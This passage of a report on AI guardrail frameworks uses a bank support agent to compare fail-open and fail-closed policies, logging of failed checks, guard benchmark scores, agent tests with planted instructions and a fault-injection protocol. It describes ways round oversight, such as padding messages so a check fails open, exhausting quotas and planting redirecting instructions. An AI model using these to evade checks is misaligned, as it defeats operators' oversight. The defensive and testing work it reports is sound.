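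A bank that fails closed therefore does better when its checks fail together, because it stops fewer requests. A bank that fails open loses its backup, because the output check that might have caught a missed attack is also down. Whatever the pattern of failures, between 0.1% and 0.5% of requests miss at least one of the five checks.

Failures also cluster in time. Availability of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If that downtime comes in a single outage and the bank fails closed, everyone using the agent may phone at once, and $D$ will probably be higher than on a normal day.

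The most doubtful assumption is that attackers have no influence over failures. Under fail-open, an attacker who can make a check fail can get a request through without having to fool the check. With attacks at 5 in 1,000, a single check's random failures would affect 1,000 requests in a million, about 5 of them attacks. If attackers add 100 messages padded to exceed the check's length limit, 105 of the 1,100 unchecked requests are attacks. The break-even ratio then falls from 199 to about 9.5, and the break-even harm from £398 to about £19.

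Failing closed instead lets an attacker deny service to other customers. If someone sends enough messages to use up the bank's Model Armor quota, the application blocks every customer's messages until the quota resets.

### Choosing a policy for each action

Failing open is easiest to justify when a check is one of several defences and a mistake does little harm or can be reversed. A bank whose chat stops whenever a toxicity classifier is slow would annoy many honest customers to prevent a few rude replies. Google Cloud says its integration is designed for high availability, and acknowledges that this can occasionally let prompts or responses through unscreened.

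Failing closed is better for payments and other actions that the bank can't easily undo. It also makes a broken check hard to miss, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's point about locked-out users. If a Claude Code hook has a mistyped path, the agent keeps working and shows only an error notice, so the hook could stay broken for weeks. With `onFailure: "block"`, the developer would find out on the first tool call.

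A framework can apply more than one policy. In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) propose a mixed policy for robots controlled by language models. An authorised person digitally signs a mission that lists the permitted robot, actions, objects, places and times. In their example, a hospital robot is allowed to carry a medicine package to Nurse Station 101. If its camera picks up a notice redirecting deliveries to Station 103, the model might propose the change, but a gate outside the model rejects it because nobody signed it. A second gate checks physical safety.

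The failure policy has three parts:

- Ordinary mission actions fail closed. The gate rejects an action if the signature is invalid, a field is missing, its information about the robot is out of date or its own code raises an error. It gives a reason and can request clarification or a newly signed mission.
- A small set of emergency actions has authorisation in advance. Examples are stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and calling for human help. A separate policy limits when the robot may use each one.
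- The robot's controller never carries out the model's raw command just because the gate has crashed. Every command has to pass through the gate.

The emergency actions prevent fail-closed behavior from becoming dangerous. For example, a robot gripping someone's arm should be able to let go even when the gate isn't working.

However, emergency permissions need narrow conditions. In an early test of AuthGuard-R, the researchers forgot to specify that the robot could return to base only when its battery was low, so the gate accepted a return that the mission's author hadn't intended. Similarly, a false alarm could keep a robot parked all day if nothing limited the "stop" action.

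This policy for crashes remains a design proposal, because the 240 live attack trials tested a working gate. In those trials, the models proposed 109 unauthorised actions, and the gate rejected all of them.

The bank could apply the same idea to its support agent:

| Action, with its check unavailable | Possible policy |
| --- | --- |
| Answer a question about opening hours | Continue, and check the reply later |
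| Send a customer's text to an outside model provider | Use a simple local pattern to mask card numbers, or stop |
| Pay a refund | Stop the payment, but let the conversation continue |
| Freeze a card that the customer reports stolen | Allow a temporary freeze, then have an employee review it |

Stopping only the refund is much less disruptive than stopping the whole conversation. This lowers $D$ in the formula but leaves $H$ for the payment unchanged, so failing closed becomes worthwhile at a lower level of risk.

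### When a missing check looks like a clean verdict

A bank that fails open needs to know which requests went through unchecked, and some products make this difficult. In OpenAI Guardrails, a check that couldn't run returns `tripwire_triggered=False`, the same value it returns for a clean message. Mend's library also reports that no rule was broken, but it adds `execution_failed`, so an application can tell a failed check from a clean message.

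If Azure's content filter fails, the unfiltered reply still arrives with HTTP status 200, the code for a successful web request, and an ordinary `finish_reason` such as `length`. The only sign of trouble is an error inside `content_filter_results` with the message "The contents are not filtered", which Microsoft advises developers to look for. An older Microsoft page, from November 2025, calls the field `content_filter_result`, without the final "s". Code that looks for the wrong name would miss the error.

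The bank's prompt-injection check normally flags 59 messages in 1,000. If it fails open for an hour and the log records each missing verdict as clean, the dashboard will show an hour without attacks instead of an outage.

When a guardrail fails closed, an outage can look like a wave of attacks. AISIX's timing metric labels a request `blocked` whether it broke a rule or the check itself failed. The separate `error_type` label distinguishes the two, since it is `none` for an ordinary rule violation. LiteLLM versions before 1.88.0 had a related bug that returned Fiddler's blocks to the client as HTTP 500, the code for a server fault. A client might therefore have retried a message that Fiddler had deliberately blocked.

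Some gateways record failures separately. LiteLLM logs a failed Gray Swan check as `guardrail_failed_to_respond`. When AISIX lets something through after a failure, it writes the cause, such as `lakera_timeout` or `bedrock_5xx`, in the `guardrail_bypassed_reason` field. The field holds only the first cause, so two failures in one request look like one. A request can also have both a bypass reason and a block, for example when the input check fails open, the provider receives the unchecked message, and the output check then blocks the reply.

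The bypass field can be empty even when AISIX hasn't checked everything. It stays empty for the undecodable batch responses described above. It also stays empty when an administrator has set `on_buffer_exceeded` to `fail_open` and AISIX releases an oversized reply, because AISIX treats this as the administrator's choice.

The bank's own log should therefore have at least three outcomes for each check: passed, violated and not checked. It can then track how often a check finishes its work:

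$$\text{completion rate} = \frac{\text{requests with a valid verdict}}{\text{requests that reached the check}}$$

Completion rate differs from coverage because a request can reach an enforcement point without getting a verdict. If the detector fails on 200 of 1,000 messages, coverage is 100% and the completion rate is 80%. The completion rate is reliable only if each layer reports its failures accurately. With Fiddler's default setting, LiteLLM would count all 200 failures as valid verdicts, and the bank would probably discover the problem only by comparing LiteLLM's log with Fiddler's or by disconnecting a detector in a test.

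## How accurately the checks decide

A check that completes can still give the wrong result. The *SoK* survey of jailbreak guardrails assesses three properties together: security (how many attacks get past), utility (how well harmless requests still work) and efficiency (the extra time and computing power). A guardrail can easily score well on one by giving up another. For example, blocking every message stops every attack but also blocks every harmless request.

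### Cloud services, classifiers and model judges

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared hosted services, open-source guards and four general language models prompted to act as moderators, using five datasets of attacks and five of mostly harmless prompts. The researchers all work at Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the services tested.

Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of flagged items that really break a rule:

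$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Each score is the average of the scores for the harmful and harmless classes, weighted by the number of examples in each. The table shows three of the ten datasets. WildJailbreak contains attacks, PHTest contains harmless prompts that sound harmful, and Awesome ChatGPT Prompts is a public collection of ordinary prompts. The times are averages from the attack tests.

| System | WildJailbreak | PHTest | Awesome ChatGPT Prompts | Seconds per check |
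| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Azure Content Safety | 0.162 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.07 |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 0.785 | 0.938 | 0.112 | 0.20 |
| Guardrails AI | 0.619 | 0.917 | 0.777 | 0.35 |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.843 | 0.920 | 0.993 | 0.05 |
| Llama Guard | 0.636 | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.96 |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-4o mini | 0.917 | 0.928 | 0.900 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 0.819 | 0.975 | 0.995 | 1.04 |
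| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 0.909 | 0.962 | 0.990 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 0.897 | 0.956 | 0.988 | 4.82 |

Azure scored best in the two columns for harmless inputs because it allowed almost everything, including most of the attacks. The test may have used only Azure's four-category content filter, without Microsoft's separate attack detector.

If every prompt in a dataset is harmless, a score of $F$ means that the guard allowed a share $F/(2-F)$ of them, so Bedrock's 0.112 means it allowed only about 6%. It may have allowed so few because many prompts in that collection tell the model to act as a character, which jailbreaks often do too.

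On WildJailbreak, all four general models did better with a detailed prompt than with a short one, but adding step-by-step reasoning was a poor use of time. It lowered the score for three of the four and took about two to five times as long. Reasoning was more useful on very long prompts, where it improved three of the four. With reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 8.6 seconds per check, so a blocking input check would make a customer of the bank wait that long before the agent started on her question.

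Kumar and colleagues conclude that every gain in safety reduces usability or speed, but their table doesn't quite support this. Enkrypt AI's service beat Guardrails AI's on all ten datasets and was faster, so a buyer could improve on every measure by switching to Enkrypt AI, if the vendor's test of its own product is fair. The trade-off is much more convincing for adjusting the settings of a single check than for choosing between products.

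NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI have both changed since the test, and newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results are therefore better evidence about the accuracy of each kind of check than about the products the bank could buy today.

### Specialised guards and general models

The evidence has shifted on whether a company should buy a specialised guard or just ask a general model. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) introduced BELLS, a benchmark covering 11 categories of harm and three families of jailbreak. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn found that simply asking a general model whether a question was "harmful or not" largely outperformed the specialised products on the market.

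The follow-up, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), is more favourable to specialised guards. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers, measuring detection, false positives, delay and cost on the same data, with one prompt for all the general models. None of its three authors works for a guardrail vendor.

| Task | Detection | Speed and cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests and responses | The best of both kinds detect 93–96%, with no significant difference | Specialised guards are about five times as fast, comparing medians |
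| Jailbreaks | General models have the higher median on three of four datasets, and fewer false positives | General models are slower, and closed frontier models cost 10 to 100 times as much |
| Prompt injection | Two dedicated detectors lead | – |

For the bank, this suggests using a small specialised guard for ordinary messages and a dedicated detector for planted instructions. Paying for a frontier model makes most sense if jailbreaks are the main worry. Within a family of general models, more capable models didn't reliably detect more, but newer or larger ones produced fewer false positives.

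The 93–96% figure probably overstates how well every system would do in practice. The dataset of requests contains 1,400 examples, 300 of them harmless, and the team left out borderline cases. A bank's real messages would include some from angry customers and some from people asking how a scam works because they have just lost money to one. Most of the harmful responses also come from a single model, although the team paraphrased them to remove traces of its style.

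Vendor-run comparisons need more caution. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* covers 24 systems in six categories, and Waibl and colleagues note that the company's products lead in most categories. In its announcement, Guardrails AI (2025) called itself "a top performer across multiple benchmarks". The scores may still be accurate, but the company chose the categories, datasets and competitors.

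The index's hallucination ranking also puts a much slower check first by a small margin. Guardrails AI ranks its own ProvenanceLLM first with a score of 0.766, ahead of Bespoke Labs' Minicheck with 0.752, but ProvenanceLLM took about six times as long. The page gives ProvenanceLLM's latency as 4.27 milliseconds, which is implausibly fast for a check that calls a language model, so the unit is probably seconds. A bank that streams its replies would be sensible to choose Minicheck for its speed.

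According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, every score in Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail registry has a record of how it was produced. The software treats two scores as comparable only if their records match, down to the dataset revision. This prevents the common mistake of comparing one vendor's 95% with another's 90% when the two come from different tests.

### Rules for finance, law and other domains

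Most of these tests use general categories such as violence or hate, which leave out much of what a bank worries about. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *POLY-GUARD* from more than 150 published policies in eight domains. They extracted over 1,000 rules, had loosely restricted models write examples that break each rule, then rewrote each example into a harmless one on the same topic. The finance rules cover fraud, insider trading and money laundering. One of the lead authors is affiliated with Virtue AI, an AI security company.

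The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for seven of the 19 guards.

| Guard | Finance | GDPR (EU privacy law) | Private messaging | Cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 2 | 64.6 | 64.4 | 49.7 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 49.6 | 32.7 | 61.2 | 81.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 58.5 | 6.0 | 62.1 | 83.5 |
| WildGuard | 86.5 | 66.4 | 76.0 | 80.2 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 90.4 | 78.2 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
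| Bedrock Guardrails | 64.1 | 43.6 | 39.1 | 80.2 |
| Azure Content Safety | 0.0 | 0.5 | 20.2 | 3.3 |

Azure's classifiers cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A request for help with money laundering contains none of these, so Azure's zero in finance doesn't mean its classifiers are broken. The benchmark partly measures whether a product's harm categories match the test's policy. The bank should first check whether they match its own policy.

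A newer version isn't always better. On rules for Instagram, the average score of the Llama Guard series rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth, but its score for hate speech fell from 0.777 to 0.734 between versions 3 and 4. Kang and colleagues conclude that newer versions cover more risks but sometimes get worse at common ones. The decline on GDPR rules looks worse, from 64.4 for Llama Guard 2 to 6.0 for Llama Guard 4. A bank that relied on Llama Guard for privacy rules could lose most of that protection by upgrading from version 2 to version 4.

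Size did not reliably predict a guard's score either. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 averaged 0.485, higher than the 8-billion-parameter version's 0.423. In the two domains where the team compared conversations with single messages, most guards did better on conversations. Crafted text made even the strongest guards miss examples they had previously caught.

The F1 score alone doesn't show how often a guard flags safe text, but half of the examples are safe, so the false-positive rate can be calculated from F1 and recall. In finance, Granite Guardian flags about 86% of unsafe examples and 4% of safe ones. In private messaging, WildGuard flags 85% of unsafe examples and about 39% of safe ones. The safe examples are deliberately difficult, so these false-positive rates would not carry over to ordinary chat, but a bank could hardly deploy a guard that stopped four in ten legitimate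 messages on sensitive topics.

### Trading misses for false blocks

Many checks produce a risk score and block anything at or above a threshold. Raising the threshold blocks fewer honest customers and misses more violations. Ray shows that this trade-off has a hard limit. Let $I$ be the information a check reads and $\beta$ the largest acceptable miss rate. Then the lowest achievable false-block rate is

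$$B^{*}_{I}(\beta) = \min \{\, \text{false-block rate of any rule that uses only } I \text{ and misses at most } \beta \,\}$$

Plotting $B^{*}_{I}$ for every $\beta$ gives a curve, and no prompt, ensemble or wrapper that uses the same information can get below it. A bad check may be well above the curve, so a better product could reduce both kinds of error. Once a check is on the curve, reducing one kind of error increases the other unless the check gets more information.

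The source of an instruction is one example of such information. Ray built 123 pairs in which the proposed action and all the wording were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. A check that reads only the action can't tell them apart better than chance. When small language models also received the source, they differed in how well they used it. A model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised version as riskier about 97% of the time (counting ties as half), one with 3 billion did so 56% of the time, and one with half a billion did no better than chance.

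Ray also tested Llama Guard 3, which returns only "safe" or "unsafe" in this setup and so gives a single point on the trade-off:

| Test | Violations flagged | Harmless items flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 tool calls written for the study | 85% | 9% |
| Instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions | 54% | 10% |

The false-block rate barely changes, but the share of missed violations triples, from 15% to 46%. According to Ray, this is because Llama Guard learned to recognise harmful content, and an instruction can break an agent's rules without containing any. For example, "Send £50 to this account" is harmful only if the customer didn't ask for it.

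That explanation is plausible, but the test made the task harder than it would be in a real agent. The AgentDojo items were bare instructions, 35 planted and 97 from users, with nothing to show where each came from. The sample is also small. With 35 violations, the 95% confidence interval around 54% runs from roughly 38% to 70%.

A strict limit on missed violations can make a check block most harmless instructions. Ray set a threshold for Gemma-2-9B, a general model used as a judge, to miss at most 10% of the AgentDojo violations. The judge missed about 1% and blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. With a target of 5%, all 23 judges in the study had to block everything, because there were too few violations to set any other threshold. This result reflects the small sample more than the quality of the judges, and a bank that tunes a check on a few dozen attacks would have the same problem.

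Adding a second check also moves the bank along the trade-off. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of attacks and wrongly block 2% of honest messages, and either can block a message. Together they miss between 0% and 20% of attacks and wrongly block between 2% and 4% of honest messages, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. A second copy of the same guard model would only add delay. Five unrelated checks, each with the same 2% error rate, could wrongly block up to 10% of honest messages.

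### When most blocks are mistakes

When 5 messages in 1,000 were attacks, most of the bank's blocks were mistakes, even with a false-block rate of 2%. Llama Guard 3's false-block rate of 9% makes the problem worse. Suppose the agent receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them break a rule, and the guard performs as it did on the 60 tool calls. It would block 85 of the violations and 891 messages that break no rule, so 91% of its 976 blocks would be mistakes.

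If $q$ is the share of messages that break a rule, $R$ is recall and $f$ is the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are correct is:

$$P = \frac{qR}{qR + (1-q)f}$$

The next table applies this to both of Llama Guard 3's results.

| Messages that break a rule | Correct blocks at 85% recall, 9% false blocks | Correct blocks at 54% recall, 10% false blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 84% |
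| 1 in 20 | 33% | 22% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.5% |

The guard is equally good in every row, and only the traffic differs. Many benchmarks resemble the first row because researchers want enough violations to measure recall. A bank's traffic is probably closer to the last two.

Better recall does little to raise the share of blocks that are correct. If one message in 100 breaks a rule, even a guard that catches every violation needs a false-block rate of about 1% or less for half of its blocks to be correct. As a rule of thumb, the false-block rate has to be lower than the share of messages that break a rule, which is hard to achieve when violations are rare.

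Running a second, slower check on flagged messages is one way to block fewer harmless ones. Suppose the bank sends the 976 flagged messages to a check that confirms 90% of the real violations and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless messages. These figures are invented and assume that the two checks err independently. The bank would then block about 77 violations and 45 harmless messages, so 63% of its blocks would be correct. It would miss 23 violations instead of 15. Only a tenth of customers would wait for the second check, so a reasoning model that takes several seconds might be acceptable.

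Overall accuracy can mislead for the same reason. NVIDIA recommends scoring a whole guardrail configuration by its policy compliance rate, the percentage of test interactions that fully comply with the rules, alongside latency and throughput. Testing the whole configuration is better than testing a classifier alone. But if only 1% of the test messages break a rule, a guardrail that never blocks anything scores 99%, while one that performs like Llama Guard 3 in the example scores about 91%. The bank would need to report missed violations and wrongly blocked messages separately.

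### Checks inside a running agent

Nearly all of these results measure the accuracy of a check's verdict on text that the researchers supplied. They don't test whether an installed framework would have passed that text to the check, acted on the verdict or handled a timeout. They also can't show what an agent does after a block. Two studies come closer to testing real use by running agents with the guardrail attached.

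Ray ran an agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes, each with a planted instruction, and repeated them with two small models judging every tool call:

| Judge | Tool calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

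The larger model ranked violations above harmless calls more reliably than the smaller one on the 60 written tool calls. But inside the agent it stopped far fewer attacks, and its effect wasn't statistically significant. The threshold is probably a large part of the reason. In the travel tasks, for example, the larger model never scored a call as high as 0.7, so it blocked nothing.

The smaller model prevented most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a guardrail, it blocked 85% of the calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. Blocking also changed what some agents did next. In a paired rerun of 389 episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the guardrail and 5 succeeded only with it.

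The other study, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested six guardrails on the same robot agent in a simulated home. The agent was given 300 safe household tasks and 300 dangerous ones, such as starting a fire. The dangerous instructions came in five jailbreak versions. The table shows five of the guardrails with GPT-4o as the planner. "Own time" is the time the guardrail itself adds per episode on safe tasks.

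| Guardrail | How it decides | Dangerous episodes intercepted | Episodes ending in harm | Own time, seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 47.7% | – |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules on each action | 19.5% | 35.6% | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading text before planning | Trained classifier | 60.0% | 20.1% | Under 1 |
| RoboGuard | Formal rules that a language model adapts to the scene | 18.0% | 23.9% | 7.59 |
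| MADRA | Debate between several model agents | 77.9% | 13.4% | 9.72 |
| RoboSafe | A language model reasons about each action | 92.8% | 5.8% | 22.81 |

Most of RoboSafe's apparent lead in safety, which the researchers credit to its checks just before each action, comes from stopping nearly everything. It intercepted 91% of the safe tasks, almost the same rate as for dangerous instructions, and task completion fell from 64.8% to 11.3%. Llama Guard's 60% interception rate for dangerous instructions is a better result, because it intercepted only 2.7% of the safe tasks.

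RoboGuard's results are harder to interpret. It intercepted few dangerous episodes but halved the share that ended in harm. The researchers attribute the drop in harm to RoboGuard making the agent replan after a violation. But they define a bypass as an episode in which the guardrail never intervenes, so replanned episodes should not count as bypasses. They may have logged some of them that way.

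Extra input made guards worse at detecting danger. When Llama Guard received the robot's camera image along with the text before planning, it intercepted 46% of dangerous episodes, down from 60% with text alone. In the planning-stage version, the image also reduced false alarms on safe tasks from 21.7% to 11.7%. Harmless retrieved passages had a similar effect on the guards tested by She et al.

Total running time can hide the delay a guardrail adds. With one text-only guard, the agent's running time was 0.96 times what it was without a guardrail, because intercepted episodes end early. A guardrail that wrongly stops more tasks can therefore look faster, so only the guardrail's own time per episode gives a fair idea of how long it makes an honest user wait.

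## How to compare whole frameworks fairly

A buyer comparing guardrail products usually finds a feature table, with a row for each product and a tick for each feature it supports. These tables are quick to read, but most come from people introducing their own product.

### What a tick hides

Wang and Li compare OpenGuardrails with four other systems on five features, including an adjustable threshold and defence against manipulation. OpenGuardrails gets all five ticks, and no other system gets more than two. ServiceNow's *AprielGuard* (2025) introduces a guard model of the same name and compares six models on five features. AprielGuard is the only model with an unqualified tick for every feature and the only one with a tick for detecting attacks on agents, an ability that ServiceNow tested on a private dataset it had built.

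Benchmark papers do this too. Naik et al. and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) both include tables in which only their own benchmark has every tick. The ticks may all be accurate, but researchers tend to list the features they set out to build, so a full row is weak evidence that a benchmark is better.

Some entries look doubtful when checked against other sources:

- Wang and Li's table describes PromptGuard 2 as English-only, with no defence against manipulation. *AprielGuard*, which used Meta's 86-million-parameter version as a baseline, describes it as multilingual and designed to detect prompt injections and jailbreaks. The two papers may have different versions in mind, but neither table gives a version.
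- AprielGuard's table has a cross for WildGuard under "Permissive", although Mozilla.ai's registry lists WildGuard under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The cross may refer to the training data.
- Wang and Li give OpenAI's moderation service a cross for adjustable thresholds, but their text says that users can approximate one by processing the results themselves.

Even an accurate tick in a comparison table can mislead. OpenGuardrails does have an adjustable threshold, with "low", "medium" and "high" set to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The system flags less text at a higher threshold. But Wang and Li also use those three words for sensitivity, and say that the system flags weaker signals at higher sensitivity. An administrator who chose "high" for safety might therefore get the most lenient setting.

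Neither table has a column for enforcement points, violation actions or execution failures. A product could have a tick in every column and still issue the £5,000 refund whenever its detector timed out.

### How settings change the winner

Measured scores are better evidence than ticks, but they can depend on settings that have little to do with the product's quality. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Its strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe, and its loose mode counts it as safe. Wang and Li report these F1 scores, multiplied by 100, on two sets of English prompts:

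| Model and mode | ToxicChat | Aegis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 68.9 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 82.8 | 76.0 |
| OpenGuardrails | 79.1 | 82.0 |

OpenGuardrails beats the strict mode on ToxicChat but loses to it on Aegis. It loses to the loose mode on ToxicChat but beats it on Aegis. Testing only one mode on one dataset could therefore favor either model, depending on which mode and dataset were chosen.

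The policy can matter as much as the threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy, so ServiceNow tested it with the policy it had written for AprielGuard. This is reasonable, but the score partly measures how well gpt-oss-safeguard works with a policy written for a competing model.

Two teams could also report different false-positive rates for the same model if they split long texts differently. PromptGuard 2 reads at most 512 tokens, so ServiceNow split longer texts into overlapping chunks and used the highest chunk score. If a check wrongly flags 2% of harmless chunks and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag about 18% of harmless texts that are ten chunks long.

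Versions and defaults also affect comparisons of whole frameworks. AISIX changed its failure default in version 0.11.0, so two testers with identical configuration files but different versions could report opposite behaviour in an outage.

### A controlled comparison and a comparison as shipped

To measure what the framework itself contributes, a tester has to keep everything else the same: the guard model, the policy, the threshold, the text the guard reads, the application and the model's replies. The guard can be a stub, a small program that flags any text containing an agreed marker word. A stub doesn't make mistakes, so if marked text gets through, the cause is the framework or its configuration. This design works only for products that accept an outside detector, so it would exclude Azure's content filter, for example, which comes with its own classifiers.

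A buyer may care more about what each product does when installed according to the vendor's instructions. To test this, the tester keeps each vendor's detectors and default settings and gives every product the same tasks.

| | Controlled comparison | Comparison as shipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | What does the framework add, given the same check? | What protection does a new customer get? |
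| Same for every product | Guard, policy, threshold, application, model replies | Tasks, agent and main model |
| Allowed to differ | The framework | Everything the vendor supplies |
| Cannot show | How good the vendor's own detectors are | Why one product did better |

If a product wins as shipped but not in the controlled comparison, its advantage probably comes from its detector or its defaults. The bank might get the same benefit by changing a setting in a framework it already uses.

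*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven MCP gateways in their default configurations. It studied how gateways present tools to an agent, not guardrail rules, but its results show why a comparison of default configurations must name the model. With GPT-5.1, agents completed more tasks through gateways that listed every tool at the start. With GPT-5.4, gateways that let the agent search for tools did better, but only after the researchers added many irrelevant tools. The agent harness also affected the results.

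Products given the same policy may not enforce the same rules. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tests Oathpost, Shaw's own control system, in which four kinds of enforcement point consult one decision service. If a tool call arrives without a network destination, the service treats a rule about permitted destinations as not applicable and allows the call. A list of approved addresses would therefore give no protection behind an MCP gateway that doesn't supply destinations.

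A tester should confirm that each product enforces the policy before measuring how useful it is. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) requires a system to pass this conformance test before the benchmark begins, because "Benchmark success cannot cure a conformance failure". The study also fixed the tasks, policy, scoring code and treatment of missing results before the run, which makes it harder to adjust the rules after seeing which system is ahead.

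### Adapters, replays and independent records

Naik and colleagues ran the same benchmark scenarios in three agent frameworks, LlamaIndex, LangChain and Vectara, using a common adapter. The adapter is a layer of code that registers the same tools in each framework, sends the same prompts and collects the results in one format. Their guardrail ran only in LlamaIndex, so they did not compare guardrail frameworks, but a tester could do so by writing a similar adapter for each one.

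Testing two guardrails in different agent frameworks could easily produce the wrong ranking. In tests by Naik and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 86.0 on e-mail tasks in LlamaIndex and 69.0 in LangChain, a larger gap than any overall gain from their guardrail. They conclude that the choice of framework made little difference, with scores varying by at most 2–3 points. However, their table shows a gap of 3.7 points between DeepSeek-V3.2's average scores, and averaging obscures much larger gaps like the one on e-mail tasks.

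The adapter also has to reconstruct tool calls from each framework's own events or message history. If a framework paid a refund but didn't record it there, it would look safer than it was.

Shaw's test suite avoids this weakness. It records the traffic between each enforcement point and the decision service, replaces the protected tool with a stub that records whether the tool ran, and compares both records with the audit log. When Shaw deliberately removed the arguments from requests, the decision stayed the same in 97 of 217 cases, and in those cases only the recorded request revealed the fault.

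Shaw also separately reports cases that an enforcement point can't carry. At the MCP gateway, 1,195 of 1,540 cases couldn't be carried. For 878 of those, the limit came from the test adapter, not the gateway, so a tester who doesn't make this distinction could blame a product for a gap in the test.

*LEANGUARD* contributes a way to count violations that took effect. Its researchers ran agents on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, then replayed the executed calls through a formal policy. An episode counted only if a forbidden call had changed something, such as a customer's order. They compared three guardrails in this way, with 1,390 episodes each:

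| Guardrail | Episodes in which a violation took effect | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28 (2.0%) | 72.7% |
| ToolSafe | 22 (1.6%) | 71.6% |
| Progent | 36 (2.6%) | 66.9% |
| LEANGUARD, with feedback | 0 (0.0%) | 70.9% |

LEANGUARD's zero violations in the replay are limited evidence of its effectiveness, because it enforces the same policy that the replay uses to define a violation. The paper acknowledges that the result holds "by construction". When a language model instead judged the episodes against the benchmark's written policy, it flagged 6.5% of LEANGUARD's episodes and 9.7% of the unguarded ones, although some of its flags were mistakes.

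The results for ToolSafe and Progent are inconclusive. Neither differs significantly from having no guardrail, and the two ran on different guard models. Violations were also rare. A study would need roughly 2,300 episodes per guardrail to have an 80% chance of detecting a guardrail that halves a 2% violation rate, at the usual 5% significance level. The replay also can't check whether a customer had consented to a change, so the counts for everything except LEANGUARD are minimums.

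The method would be fairer if someone with no product in the test wrote the policy. Each guardrail would enforce that policy as well as it could, and testers would count what got through during the replay.

A replay still depends on an accurate record of what ran, such as the one Toyoda and colleagues' kernel sensor produces. Their tests can also expose made-up log entries, because a control must copy each action's identifier from the request. The team fixes every component to an exact software build, so someone else can repeat the run later.

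### A proposed fault-injection protocol

Fault injection means breaking part of a system on purpose to see how the rest responds. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, used it to test several configurations of one agent runtime. Xu replayed 96 captured model responses, injected ten kinds of fault and recorded the effects in the target system separately from the runtime's log. Actions with invalid authorisation took effect in all 100 fail-open trials and none of the 100 fail-closed trials.

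Even with a result of zero in 100 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence, if the trials were independent. Xu's trials reused a small set of actions, so the uncertainty is probably greater.

Shaw found a different kind of fault. One enforcement point couldn't process certain unusual inputs, so it never queried the decision service about them. It blocked the call in a fail-closed session but let it through in a fail-open session, where the only trace was an incremented counter. Automatically generated test cases found the fault after hand-written ones had missed it.

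Xu and Shaw each tested a single system. The protocol proposed below would apply their methods to several guardrail frameworks, but it has not been tested as a whole.

1. Replace the bank's refund tool with a stub that records every payment in a ledger the framework can't edit. Put a proxy between the framework and its detector so that the tester can delay or change the detector's answers.
2. Script the model's replies so that every framework receives the same two requests, a permitted £12 refund and a forbidden £5,000 refund.
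3. Run both requests without a fault. Continue only if the framework pays the £12 and stops the £5,000.
4. Write a schedule that gives every framework the same fault at the same step.
5. Inject the faults one at a time, first with the vendor's defaults and then with the strictest failure settings.
6. Remove the fault and repeat step 3 to confirm that the framework has started checking again.

| Fault | How to inject it | What to look for |
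| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | Hold the verdict until just before the timeout, then until after it | Whether the refund waits, and whether a retry pays it twice |
| Disconnection | Close the connection before the detector answers, then refuse new connections | Whether both produce the same result |
| Error | Return HTTP 500, then 429 (too many requests) | Whether the framework retries, and for how long |
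| Malformed verdict | Return a successful response with an empty body, a missing field or a score of 1.7 | Whether the framework treats it as a clean verdict |
| Size limit | Send a request longer than the limit, with the forbidden part at the end | Whether the framework checks only the beginning |

Existing tools can produce some of these faults. NetEm, described in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), adds delay, loss and corruption to real network traffic. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) provides a method that can be adapted for malformed verdicts. It replaced tools' results with empty or incomplete content while still returning HTTP 200, so no error alerted the agent.

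The fixed schedule in step 4 follows *ContinuityBench* (2026), which gives two competing proxies the same failure at the same turn of each conversation. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses random faults instead. Every method gets the same set of random seeds, but the seed for each fault also depends on the method, so two methods could face different faults on the same task.

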